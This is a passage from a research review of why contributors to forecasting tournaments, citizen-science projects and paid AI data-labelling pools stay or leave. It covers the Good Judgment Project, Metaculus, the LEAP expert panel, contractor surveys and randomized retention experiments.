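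In Year 1, 653 of the participants traded in prediction markets and the other 1,593 stated probabilities directly. The researchers randomly assigned each person in the second group to one of nine conditions, which combined three training options with three ways of working. People received either no training or about 45 minutes of training in imagining different futures or reasoning about probabilities. They worked alone, worked alone but could see others' forecasts, or discussed the questions in teams.

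Because participants were randomly assigned, the groups should have started with a similar mix of ability and persistence. Teamwork and both kinds of training improved accuracy. For forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question, untrained people working alone averaged a Brier score of 0.40, while teams trained in probability averaged 0.30.

Attrition of 7% is too low to explain results of this size. If the people who left would have scored one standard deviation worse than those who stayed, including them would worsen a group's average by 0.07 standard deviations. Judging by the published test statistics, teams beat people who only saw others' forecasts by about a third of a standard deviation. Teams and trained forecasters answered fewer questions than the others in Year 1, so an organiser who judged teaming and training by the number of questions answered would have rejected both.

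After Year 1, the project picked its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, and called them superforecasters. It took five from each of the 12 conditions, including the markets, so that people who had worked alone without training weren't at a disadvantage. In Year 2 they worked in five teams of 12 and were by far the most accurate group. Their forecasts from the first week of a question had an average score of 0.25, compared with 0.38 to 0.46 in the other groups (lower is better), a lead too early to come from checking back more often as news arrived.

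If the superforecasters had merely been lucky in Year 1, their results should have fallen back towards the average in Year 2, and they didn't. But the project left no equally good forecasters in ordinary teams for comparison, so the superforecasters' success could be due to ability, stimulating colleagues, the flattering title or effort. Superforecasters answered 95 questions on average and made 7.8 forecasts on each, while members of regular teams answered 61 and made 1.6. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 740 forecasts per superforecaster and 100 per regular team member. On that basis, the 60 superforecasters, about 6% of those who stated probabilities directly, made perhaps a third of the year's forecasts.

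*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, followed 743 of the project's forecasters over both years and found that the same people tended to do well throughout. Time spent on a question and frequent updating predicted accuracy, as did intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. The correlation in the earlier formula between how much work people did and how accurate they were was probably positive, so concentration of work would have helped the pooled forecast. The training and teamwork experiments show that people can improve, but the link between effort and accuracy could also arise because good forecasters enjoy the task more.

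### Paid crowds

IARPA later sponsored a competition to combine human forecasts with those of statistical models. One entrant was SAGE, a platform that recruited most of its forecasters through Mechanical Turk and others through advertisements on blogs and in periodicals. *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020) used data from 2,240 people who made 98,258 forecasts on 375 questions. Participants could choose their questions. The Mechanical Turk workers received $16 for two hours' work and an invitation to return each week.

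The median SAGE participant made 32 forecasts, the mean was 44, and the busiest participant made 1,339. The mean was 1.4 times the median, compared with more than four times among the unpaid annotators of Icelandic blog comments, so SAGE's participants seem to have shared the work more evenly. Paying for sessions of fixed length may be one reason. Because participants could choose their questions, coverage was uneven. Each question had between 8 and 669 forecasters, so losing one matters more on some questions than on others. Huang and colleagues attribute the variation in coverage mainly to how much research a question needed.

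The season that Benjamin and colleagues studied ran for eight months in 2019 and was more selective. CloudResearch, a recruitment company, admitted only workers who had previously taken part in long studies, and removed people during the season if their written reasons were poor. The 547 participants received $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, including three updates where possible. They averaged 134 forecasts each, about three times as many as in the earlier data, although the two periods may have differed in length. Women made up 42% of this group, compared with at most 17% of the Good Judgment Project's entrants.

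Benjamin and colleagues don't report a retention rate, but the weekly minimum of five forecasts per session limits how many sessions participants could have completed. They made 134 forecasts on average, which means at most 27 sessions each in a season of roughly 35 weeks. Even after prescreening, the average participant missed at least a fifth of the weeks. The researchers say that the recruitment system prioritized retention over rewarding accuracy, and that a different balance would probably have changed forecast quality.

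They also simulated how the combined forecast would change with fewer people or fewer forecasts. When they deleted participants at random, including forecasts from statistical models partly protected the combined forecast. In a separate simulation, they excluded the worst performers each time a batch of questions closed.

| Forecasts kept | Share of all forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.397 |
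| A random selection | 62% | 0.402 |
| Those left after excluding the worst performers | 61% | 0.376 |
| The same, with a limit on popular questions | 38% | 0.375 |

Losing 38% of the forecasts at random made the score about 1% worse, while losing a similar share by excluding weak forecasters made it about 5% better. The effect of drop-off on a factual task therefore depends much more on who leaves than on how many people leave. But participants don't leave in order of accuracy, so an organiser can't expect the same gain from waiting for people to quit.

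### The average contribution and the average user

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can join and answer as many or as few questions as they like. The site combines their answers into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In the Metaculus Journal, Metaculus employee Nikos Bosse examined how much each user contributes to this prediction. For every user and question, he recalculated the community prediction without that user and compared its Brier score with that of the original. He used the version of the score that runs from 0 to 1, in which a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

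The average contribution improved the community prediction, but the average user made it slightly worse. Both can be true because the first average weights every contribution equally, while the second weights every user equally. Suppose Metaculus had ten users. One forecasts on 100 questions and improves the score by 0.0010 each time. The other nine forecast on two questions each and worsen it by 0.0005 each time.

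- Averaged over contributions, the effect is (100 × 0.0010 − 18 × 0.0005) / 118, an improvement of about 0.0008.
- Averaged over users, it is (0.0010 − 9 × 0.0005) / 10, a worsening of 0.00035.

The first calculation counts the busy user 100 times and the second counts them once. The contribution-weighted and sign-up averages for the pool of 1,000 differed in the same way. The real data fit this explanation, because users who had forecast on at least 100 questions improved the community prediction on average.

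These results don't imply that Metaculus should turn occasional users away. Bosse removed one person at a time and kept everyone else, so the results don't show what would happen if all the occasional users left at once. The effects were also small, with more than 90% of contributions changing the score by less than 2%. Bosse describes the analysis as exploratory and ran no statistical tests. Occasional users may also become prolific later.

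A person's Brier score is an imperfect guide to whether they are worth keeping. Someone who copies the community prediction can score well and add no information. If the community gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen, someone who said 40% pulled the community in the right direction, even if their forecasts usually score badly. Bosse also noticed that people tend to forecast closer to the community prediction as they gain experience. Long-standing members may therefore provide less independent information than their accuracy suggests.

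### Expert panels

Organisers of expert panels choose whom to invite, so they can compare the people invited with those who take part. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and had incentives to argue persuasively and forecast accurately. The institute later analysed 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI.

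Attrition can't be calculated from the total of 169 without the number who began. The Forecasting Research Institute has published more about recruitment for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has sent out a survey on the future of AI roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, or waves. The figures for Wave 2 alone come from the institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

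| Group | Approached | Completed at least one of the first three waves | Completed Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | about 4,000 | 339 | 277 |
| Superforecasters | 67 | 60 | 58 |
| Public | about 2,600 at first | 1,400 | 1,022 |

About 8% of the experts took part, compared with 90% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters also spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts, although they were paid half as much per survey ($83 against $167). They had already shown persistence in earlier tournaments, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how other people would respond to the same terms. Most of the public group had also shown persistence, because the institute mainly invited people who had been highly engaged in its earlier projects, some of which lasted several weeks.

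The panel lost far more experts before the first survey than after it. The number of completed expert surveys fell by 23% between Waves 1 and 2, then by 4% between Waves 2 and 3. (These published figures are not quite consistent, since a 23% fall to 277 implies about 360 experts in Wave 1, but only 339 completed any of the three waves.) Willingness to join also varied by field. About 11% of policy experts on the original and expanded invitation lists took part, compared with 3.5% of those in the AI industry.

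Murphy and colleagues checked whether the experts who took part resembled those they had invited. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they will do the most good, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. The broad definition included anyone whose work focused on AI safety. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Both groups might well hold unusual views on the future of AI, so these differences in who responded could change an average forecast.

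The researchers corrected for the imbalance by raking, a method that adjusts people's weights for one characteristic after another until the totals are close to their targets. They used age, experience, gender, continent, education, ties to Effective Altruism and employment at a leading laboratory. After weighting, people with ties to Effective Altruism counted for 12% of the sample and laboratory staff for 16%. The forecasts hardly changed, which suggests that the imbalance had little effect on the results. But if 8% of the 339 experts worked at leading laboratories, only about 27 people represent all the laboratory staff invited. Weighting can't show whether colleagues who ignored the invitation would have agreed with them. The researchers didn't weight the superforecasters.

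### Following the panel into 2026

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first about how important AI will be to society by 2040. Respondents used a scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

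The comparison uses the same people, so the rise can't have come from sceptics leaving. It doesn't show how the views of those who left would have changed. At most 399 experts and superforecasters could have completed Wave 1, so at least 66% of those who did also completed Wave 8 about nine months later. This is good retention compared with most oversight pools, but it is measured from the first completed survey and excludes the nine in ten experts who never took part.

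Attrition could also change the answers to some of LEAP's own questions. In Wave 8, LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If 100 people remained on the panel and 45 of them thought it did, the answer would be no. If 20 of the 55 doubters then left, the 45 would make up 56% of the remaining 80 and the answer would become yes, although nobody had changed their mind and AI had not improved.

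An earlier LEAP question has a similar problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the survey instead asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. To answer well, respondents must also guess who will still be on the panel in 2030.

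Changes between the later waves are harder to judge. The institute's summaries of Wave 9 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026) and Wave 10, which ended in July 2026 (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*), give each group's median forecast but not the number of respondents. Without those numbers, or a comparison of the same people across waves, a small shift in a median could reflect either changed opinions or a different set of respondents.

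### The people who set the human standard

Forecasting crowds also serve as benchmarks for AI systems and, as with human baselines for software tasks, the result depends heavily on who is in the crowd. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, ranks AI systems and human groups by a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081, ahead of GPT-4.5 at 0.101 (lower is better). AI had already overtaken the median member of the public, who ranked only 22nd.

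ForecastBench's superforecaster score comes from one exercise in 2024. To contribute, a person had to have forecast for long enough to build up a record, finished near the top and still been willing to take part. ForecastBench has kept the score fixed, so later departures don't affect it. But AI systems now answer different questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters relies on an adjustment for question difficulty.

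Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) lists several reasons why AI might beat the superforecasters' score without being better at forecasting in general. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps. New AI systems also take the test every two weeks, so one could eventually beat the score by luck. Good Judgment adds that the benchmark doesn't capture the benefits of teamwork or of updating a forecast, which gave superforecasters part of their advantage in the original tournament. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation, but these objections are reasonable. Superforecasters still led the overall ranking when the essay was written in early 2026.

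In the Metaculus Cup, a recurring forecasting tournament, an AI system's rank depends on which entrants it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports one system's rank in each of three seasons, both among all entrants and among people who forecast on more than 75% of the questions.

| Season | AI system's rank | All entrants | Frequent forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | 551 | 51 |
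| Autumn 2025 | 23rd | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | 1,130 | 54 |

In spring 2026 the AI system finished in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of the frequent forecasters. It held the same numerical position in both lists, so everyone who beat it was a frequent forecaster. If points build up over the season, a high rank among all entrants partly reflects continued participation, because people who answered only a few questions had little chance of finishing above the system, however good their judgment. An AI system can answer every question, while a human entrant may have missed some between spring and autumn because of a holiday.

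The most recent comparison with Metaculus's combined forecasts runs to May 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI was then approaching the community prediction but was still far behind Metaculus's professional forecasters. Newer models may have closed the gap since, as the essay's title implies. The professionals are a small group chosen for their skill. Anyone can contribute to the community prediction, but if Bosse's results still hold, much of its accuracy comes from the minority of users who have kept forecasting.

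## Surveys, interviews and reporting on why people stay or leave

Logs and tournament records show when people stop contributing but seldom why, so researchers, unions and journalists have asked them. The evidence on volunteers is stronger because researchers have compared volunteers' stated motives with what they did. Much of the evidence on paid data workers comes from campaigning organisations and news reports. It covers a kind of attrition rare among volunteers, in which people want to continue but the work disappears.

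### Volunteers' motives and their records

Many studies use the Volunteer Functions Inventory, a questionnaire about six motives for volunteering. The motives are supporting a cause ("values"), learning ("understanding"), strengthening social ties ("social"), improving job prospects ("career"), feeling better about oneself ("enhancement") and escaping one's troubles ("protective").

Cox, Oh and Simmons (2018), in *Doing Good Online*, gave volunteers on five Zooniverse projects a shortened version and matched 1,915 replies to each person's activity on the site. The table shows the average difference in activity for each extra unit on a motive's scale. The percentages are converted from the published coefficients, which adjust for the other motives, background and how long ago the person joined. A dash marks an association that was not statistically significant even at the lenient 10% level.

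| Motive | Images classified | Days active | Time from first to last classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | +29% | +18% | +57% |
| Understanding | +23% | +13% | – |
| Protective | +30% | – | – |
| Enhancement | – | – | – |
| Social | −10% | −7% | −9% |
| Career | −32% | −19% | −21% |

Volunteers who hoped to help their careers did less and stopped sooner, but few volunteers had this motive. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with statements about career benefits was below 3, compared with about 5.5 for statements about learning. Age, sex, education and income made no detectable difference, whereas age was a strong predictor among CoCoRaHS rainfall observers.

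Some of these results are weaker than they look. Cox and colleagues conclude that learning is associated with all their measures of activity and retention, but they found no association between learning and the time from first to last classification. The largest figure in the table, 57%, comes from their least reliable scale. One of the three statements used to measure "values" was that taxes fund research adequately, which is an opinion about policy, not a reason to volunteer.

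The survey also came after most of the activity it was meant to explain. The median respondent had joined nearly three years earlier, so people who stayed may have come to care about the science because they stayed. Learning as a motive was more strongly associated with activity among the busiest volunteers but less strongly with retention among the longest-serving. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that volunteers' motives change during their time on the site. But they compared different people at a single point in time, and the same pattern would appear if each person's motives stayed the same and people with different motives left at different times.

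*Retaining volunteers in volunteer computing projects* (Darch and Carusi, 2010) describes a conflict between volunteers' stated motives and their behaviour. The study covers climateprediction.net, a BOINC project on which a single climate simulation took an ordinary computer about four months, and draws on 35 open-ended questionnaires and many forum discussions. About 80% of active volunteers belonged to a group the paper calls the "Lay Public", who had little other contact with science. They said they took part to help science and society, and were offended by the suggestion that they wanted credits, the points the project awards for computing. Yet many complained when the credits stopped updating, and some threatened to leave.

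Darch and Carusi argue that the credits reassured these volunteers that their simulations were advancing the science. This is plausible, but someone who enjoyed the competition and didn't want to admit it would behave the same way. Either way, an organiser who believed the stated motives and abolished the credits would probably have lost volunteers.

The loss could have been much larger in computing power than in people. The "Super-Crunchers", about 10% of active volunteers, had earned roughly 60% of all credits and stayed mainly for the prestige that high scores brought. An earlier survey of BOINC users had found that about three-quarters cared about the importance of the science and fewer than one in six cared about whether credits were awarded fairly and quickly. Because a survey of motives counts each person once, its totals can easily obscure what matters to the few who contribute most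 of the work.

### Motives for joining and motives for staying

The Belgian soybean project is a better test because Vanden Berghen and colleagues asked participants about their motives at the start and then recorded who dropped out. They also surveyed 352 members of the public recruited through a market-research agency. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

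| Motive | Participants compared with the public | Participants who finished compared with those who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Values | +0.32 | −0.03 |
| Understanding | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Social | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Enhancement | −0.29 | −0.04 |
| Career | −0.63 | −0.14 |
| Protective | −0.76 | −0.05 |

Motives distinguished participants from the public far better than they distinguished finishers from drop-outs. After adjustment for other characteristics, none of the six motives predicted who would reach the end. The 421 finishers and the 388 people who dropped out both averaged 5.3 out of 7 for values. If the researchers had surveyed only the finishers, who averaged 2.8 for career, they might have concluded that altruism keeps people going.

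Age and a sense of moral obligation predicted staying. Finishers were 55 on average and drop-outs 49, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, and finishers scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on obligation. Each extra point on the seven-point obligation scale was associated with about 4 percentage points more complete data, as was each extra nine years of age. Participants' stated intention to take part predicted staying poorly. Finishers scored only 0.18 standard deviations higher on it, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

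A sense of obligation had the opposite association in the corporate programme that Allf and Larson studied. They asked 388 employees, many of whom had not yet started volunteering, to rate 15 statements about their reasons for taking part on a scale from 0 to 10. Reasons such as enjoyment and the value of science averaged 7.8, while reasons involving pressure, such as guilt or encouragement from colleagues, averaged 4.3. After adjustment, each extra point for pressure was associated with about 4% fewer hours, and enjoyment and interest had no statistically significant association with hours. Even across the whole pressure scale, the difference is only about an hour for someone who would otherwise give three. Previous experience of citizen science had a stronger association, with 57% more hours.

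The two studies asked about obligation in very similar words. The soybean survey included the statement "I would feel guilty if I didn't volunteer for this citizen science project", and the company survey included "Because I'd feel bad if I didn't do citizen science". The results probably differed because the soybean gardeners had to do more to meet their obligation. Some employees wrote that they were taking part to fill their hours on a company volunteering day, and one session was enough for that. The gardeners had each accepted one of 1,200 places in a project that ran until the harvest. If this explanation is right, organisers of oversight pools who appeal to duty should ask for a fixed amount of work with a clear end.

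### Why paid workers stay

Paid data workers may stay for reasons that have little to do with interest in the task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy organisation TechEquity, reports on a survey of 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. The union is part of the Communications Workers of America and organises staff and contractors who work for Google's parent company. The respondents rated search results, wrote and judged chatbot answers, or tested models for 28 contractors.

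The respondents' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who earns $435 for 29 hours and waits another eight unpaid earns less than $12 an hour. More than half of the respondents received no pay for the tests they took to qualify for work. Unpaid tests are likely to deter people who can't afford to work for nothing, so the tests may select for income as well as skill.

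Pools also lose some judgments from people who stay. About 69% of respondents had to finish each task within an estimated time, and more than half of them said this time was often too short for accurate work. Over 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. The skipped tasks are presumably the long or difficult ones, which then go to people who are willing to hurry.

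Many stayed because the work was remote and flexible. About a third of respondents reported a disability, and interviewees described colleagues who couldn't hold a conventional job because of illness or caring duties. Others needed the money. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who labelled data for Invisible Technologies described an "existential crisis" about the work but stayed to pay the bills.

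People who stay for these reasons may still judge carefully. Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues surveyed 100 crowdworkers in 16 countries for *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* and found that they took pride in their work. Others stay but stop trying, and they would still count as successes in a retention figure. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, the journalist Joseph Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who felt guilty about having trained models for several AI companies and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

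### Removal by the firm

A contractor's log may end because the worker resigned, the company suspended or dismissed them, or the project finished. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of respondents said a company had suspended them, and 88% of these received no pay while suspended. One worker lost access to the platform Outlier for three months, supposedly for breaking its guidelines, and regained it only after a manager intervened. The worker suspected that an automated system had made a mistake. Only 14% of respondents thought the standards for remaining in good standing were completely clear.

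Firms dismiss some people to protect data quality. Joseph Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI's models. Such projects can involve more than ten thousand people. The rules forbid contractors to use AI for their work, and two of the three said firms had dismissed people for doing so. One contractor who admitted using AI shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

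Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each on average. A Mercor spokesperson told Joseph Cox that the company's contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

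Confirming that a contractor has used AI may be difficult. One of the documents tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead. Warning signs include repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast completion. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and that reviewers correctly identify 80% of them but also wrongly suspect 5% of the rest. They would flag 400 people who used AI and 475 who didn't. Requiring several suspicious pieces of work before dismissing anyone would reduce the errors, but it wouldn't protect honest contractors whose natural style keeps triggering suspicion. Reviewers are also told not to explain to people why they are under suspicion, since this would help cheats to hide, but withholding the reasons makes a mistaken accusation harder to answer.

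Firms also end projects for reasons unrelated to anyone's work. In November 2025 Mercor closed Musen, a project for Meta that employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor cited changes in the project's scope and then offered contractors a new project at $16 an hour instead of $21. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* adds that several contractors had expected the work to last until the end of the year. Both accounts rely on reporting by Business Insider. A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but declined to say which details were wrong.

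When a firm dismisses people for poor work, it deliberately changes the mix of judgments it collects. If it identifies careless work correctly, accuracy should improve, but if it treats unusual opinions as errors, the range of views will narrow. Cancelling a whole project shouldn't favour careful or careless people within it, because both lose their work. Selection happens afterwards, when people decide whether to accept the replacement, and those with better options are the most likely to refuse a 24% pay cut. Someone studying Mercor's logs would therefore need to separate the people who never received a new offer from those who turned one down.

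Cancellations can also affect the work of those who stay. Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge on the people training AI draws, according to Longreads, on interviews with dozens of workers. A Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a writer using the name Katya, who joined several hundred people composing questions, model answers and marking criteria for a chatbot. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. When Mercor offered her another on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after signing, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Insecure work can therefore concentrate tasks among fewer people, because workers do as many as they can before the supply runs out, and some of the resulting judgments come from exhausted people.

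When a platform closes, all its contributors leave at once. Mechanical Turk supplied most of the people in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming exercise. In October 2026, Krista Pawloski, who had first used it in 2008, wrote about its end for In These Times in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*. A closure also makes it harder for researchers to follow up with members of an earlier pool whose only link to the study was their platform account.

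### Disturbing material

Some oversight workers have to read, watch or provoke violent and abusive material. About 70% of the respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. Employers offered no mental-health support to 62% of respondents, and only 1% had a limit on the time they spent with such content. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), by Germany's development agency GIZ, describes a similar lack of support in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, based on desk research, existing data and consultations.

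In the US interviews, distress didn't always lead people to leave. A worker for the contractor Telus had seen videos of people dying and of animals being tortured, but feared that opting out would mean having no tasks. Another said the work sometimes forced them to stop altogether. A third, who had post-traumatic stress disorder, kept quiet for fear of losing the job. A former victims' advocate, however, always signed up for sensitive tasks because they knew how to cope and felt someone had to do it.

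The people most sensitive to a harm may be the first to stop judging it. If so, the remaining raters would be more tolerant than the original group, and a model trained on their ratings would learn a laxer standard. The interviews make this plausible, but the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey didn't test it, because it didn't compare the ratings of people who stopped with those of people who continued. The remaining raters could even be less tolerant than the original group. A former victims' advocate may recognise abuse that other raters miss, and a distressed worker with no savings may stay longer than a calm one who can easily find another job.

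An organiser could test the idea by asking all recruits to rate the same few mild examples before they see anything worse. If people who later opted out had called 60% of the examples harmful, and people who stayed had called 40% harmful, the two groups would have differed before the work could affect them. Asking the stayers to rate the examples again after three months would show whether they had also become more tolerant with exposure. An initial difference calls for recruiting or reweighting, while growing tolerance might call for shorter spells of work.

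The remedies workers propose would affect the pool differently. About 35% of respondents wanted to be able to opt out of sensitive work. This would protect them, but it could leave that work to the people it bothers least. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer for the contractor Accenture, suggested moving everyone to other work at the same pay after six months to a year. Fixed rotation would mean training replacements more often, but people would leave on a schedule rather than when they could no longer bear the work.

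Red-teamers can also have a financial reason to quit. A former Outlier worker described tasks that gave people two hours to make a model misbehave and paid nothing if they failed. Suppose every session takes the full two hours and a success pays $40. A red-teamer who succeeds 80% of the time earns an average of $16 an hour. If developers make the model safer and the success rate falls to 40%, that drops to $8 an hour. People would then have the strongest reason to leave when the remaining faults are hardest to find, and those who stayed would have little reason to try an unfamiliar attack. Paying by the hour would avoid this, though the organiser would need another way to check effort.

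### Who is left to answer

Most surveys miss people who left quickly. Suppose a company hires 12 people every month, six of whom leave after one month and six after two years. At any moment it employs six short-term workers and 144 long-term ones. In a survey of current staff, 96% would be long-term workers, although half of all recruits leave after a month. The AWU-CWA and TechEquity respondents had been with their employer for a median of one year, but that figure doesn't measure how long a typical recruit stays. The survey did reach some former workers, which a company's own staff survey would not.

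Darch and Carusi could recruit only active volunteers for their questionnaire, because they had to contact people through the project's forums or messages shown at login. By then, nearly five out of six people who had registered for BOINC projects had stopped taking part. The researchers also read old forum posts by people who had left, but someone who explains their departure on a forum probably cared more than someone who just uninstalled the program.

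Even when researchers have a complete log of participation, they can underestimate how much survey-takers differ from other volunteers. In Allf and Larson's programme, the share who took part only once was nine percentage points lower among survey-takers than among all volunteers. The researchers call the effect small because an index of association was at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this index is bound to be low when one group is as small as the survey-takers, who were about 3% of the volunteers, so the nine-point gap is a better measure of the difference. Zooniverse respondents may also have been unusually persistent. Cox and colleagues found that respondents' classification counts closely matched those of all volunteers, but the median respondent had been active on eight days. Most users in the projects that Sauermann and Franzoni followed took part on only one day, though that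 study counted each project separately and covered a shorter period.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity are campaigning organisations that use their survey results to argue for union rights. They advertised the survey on social media and through worker networks, where people with grievances may be more likely to respond, so the percentages describe the 160 respondents and not US data workers in general. Their report includes no replies from the contracting companies it criticises, and it gives the share of independent contractors as 19% in one place and 23% in another. Pawloski, the Mechanical Turk worker, appears in both this report and the *In These Times* article, so the two are not fully independent.

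The findings still have some value. Respondents can say reliably whether they signed a consent form or received pay while waiting, even if the survey can't establish how common either is. The report also includes material that doesn't help its campaign, such as workers' appreciation of flexible hours and pride in the work. Some workers are also under pressure not to complain. GIZ finds that non-disclosure agreements routinely stop workers from reporting harm, and Joseph Cox's sources spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press.

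Labelling companies could collect better evidence by copying the soybean project and asking people at sign-up about their motives, finances and tolerance for disturbing material. When people leave, the companies could pay a random sample of them to answer a few questions within days of their last task. An outside researcher would need to hold the answers, because people who hope for another project have good reason not to tell the company why they quit the last one.

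## Randomized experiments on keeping contributors

An organiser can test whether a change in pay, sign-up rules or messages keeps contributors by giving it to a random part of the pool. Surveys can suggest why people leave, but they can't show whether such a change would keep them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference in how many stay must come from the change or from chance. The Good Judgment Project tested training and teamwork this way, and other researchers have used the method, or something close to it, to test ways of keeping contributors. The trials in this section involved fossil labels, galaxies, games and questionnaires, so they are only indirect evidence about people who rate chatbot answers or attack models.

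### Sign-up

Manchester Museum has about 100,000 fossils, half of them missing from its database. In 2015 it launched a website where volunteers typed in the labels from photographs. *To Sign Up, or not to Sign Up*, by Jay, Dunne and colleagues, reports an experiment from the site's first six weeks. The site randomly sent visitors either to a page that required them to create an account or straight to the fossils, where registration was optional.

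Of the 383 visitors who had to register, 32 (8.4%) contributed. Of the 445 who could start at once, 57 (12.8%) did, an increase of 53%. The paper gives the increase as 62%, apparently because it divides rounded percentages. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 8.6 percentage points, so the true benefit could be negligible or large. The group sizes also raise a doubt, because a split as uneven as 383 to 445 would happen only about 3% of the time if each visitor had an equal chance of either page. Visitors who refused the site's tracking cookie counted as new people whenever they came back, which may have inflated one group more than the other.

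Visitors who could start at once supplied 621 labels, compared with 269 from the other group. However, 14 people who chose to register supplied 354 of the 621, and one of them supplied 137. Among contributors, labels per person did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers scored the quality of a random 5% of the entries on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 2.87 where registration was compulsory and 2.71 among people who never registered, but the difference was not significant. With only about 13 entries from each group, the check could easily have missed a moderate difference. The trial didn't examine who the extra contributors were.

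Jay and colleagues recommend letting people contribute before they register, but the organiser of an oversight pool would then know less about them. When the museum made registration optional, more people took part, but only 14 contributors had accounts, compared with 32 when it was compulsory. An organiser who knows nothing about most contributors can't ask them relevant questions at sign-up, follow them over time or find out what those who left thought. A compromise would be to ask everyone the same short question before the first task and leave the account until later.

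### The first task

Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, recruited 225 people through Prolific for two short games and a follow-up survey, about half an hour's work in total. They randomly assigned each person to an advertised rate of $7.25 or $14.50 an hour, and to short or long instructions. The long version described the tasks, warned that some people found the game boring, explained that drop-outs damage the data, and required people to type a promise to finish. Nobody received money until they had completed both parts.

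| Group | Started | Left | Attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower pay, short instructions | 64 | 28 | 44% |
| Lower pay, long instructions | 58 | 21 | 36% |
| Higher pay, short instructions | 51 | 12 | 24% |
| Higher pay, long instructions | 52 | 12 | 23% |

Only pay had a statistically significant effect. Of the 73 people who left, 65 left before finishing the games. The trial is therefore good evidence that higher pay gets more people to finish a repetitive first task, but weak evidence that it brings them back for a second.

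Higher pay kept more of each group's original members but made completed sessions more expensive. People who left earned nothing, so a completed session cost about $3.60 at the lower rate and $7.25 at the higher one. Prolific offered each vacated place to someone new until every group had 40 people who had finished the games. Getting 80 people to finish took 122 recruits at the lower rate and 103 at the higher one. An organiser who counts only finished sessions, and ignores fairness, would choose the lower rate.

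The long instructions combined three remedies that Zhou and Fishbach had tested on Mechanical Turk in 2016. According to Ritchey and colleagues, those remedies had cut attrition in a five-minute survey from about 50% to about 20%. Benbunan-Fich (2023), another review, reports a smaller drop in Zhou and Fishbach's studies, from 30% to 20%. In the Prolific trial, attrition across both pay rates was 35% with the short instructions and 30% with the long ones. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a 17-point decrease to a 7-point increase, so the long instructions may still have helped.

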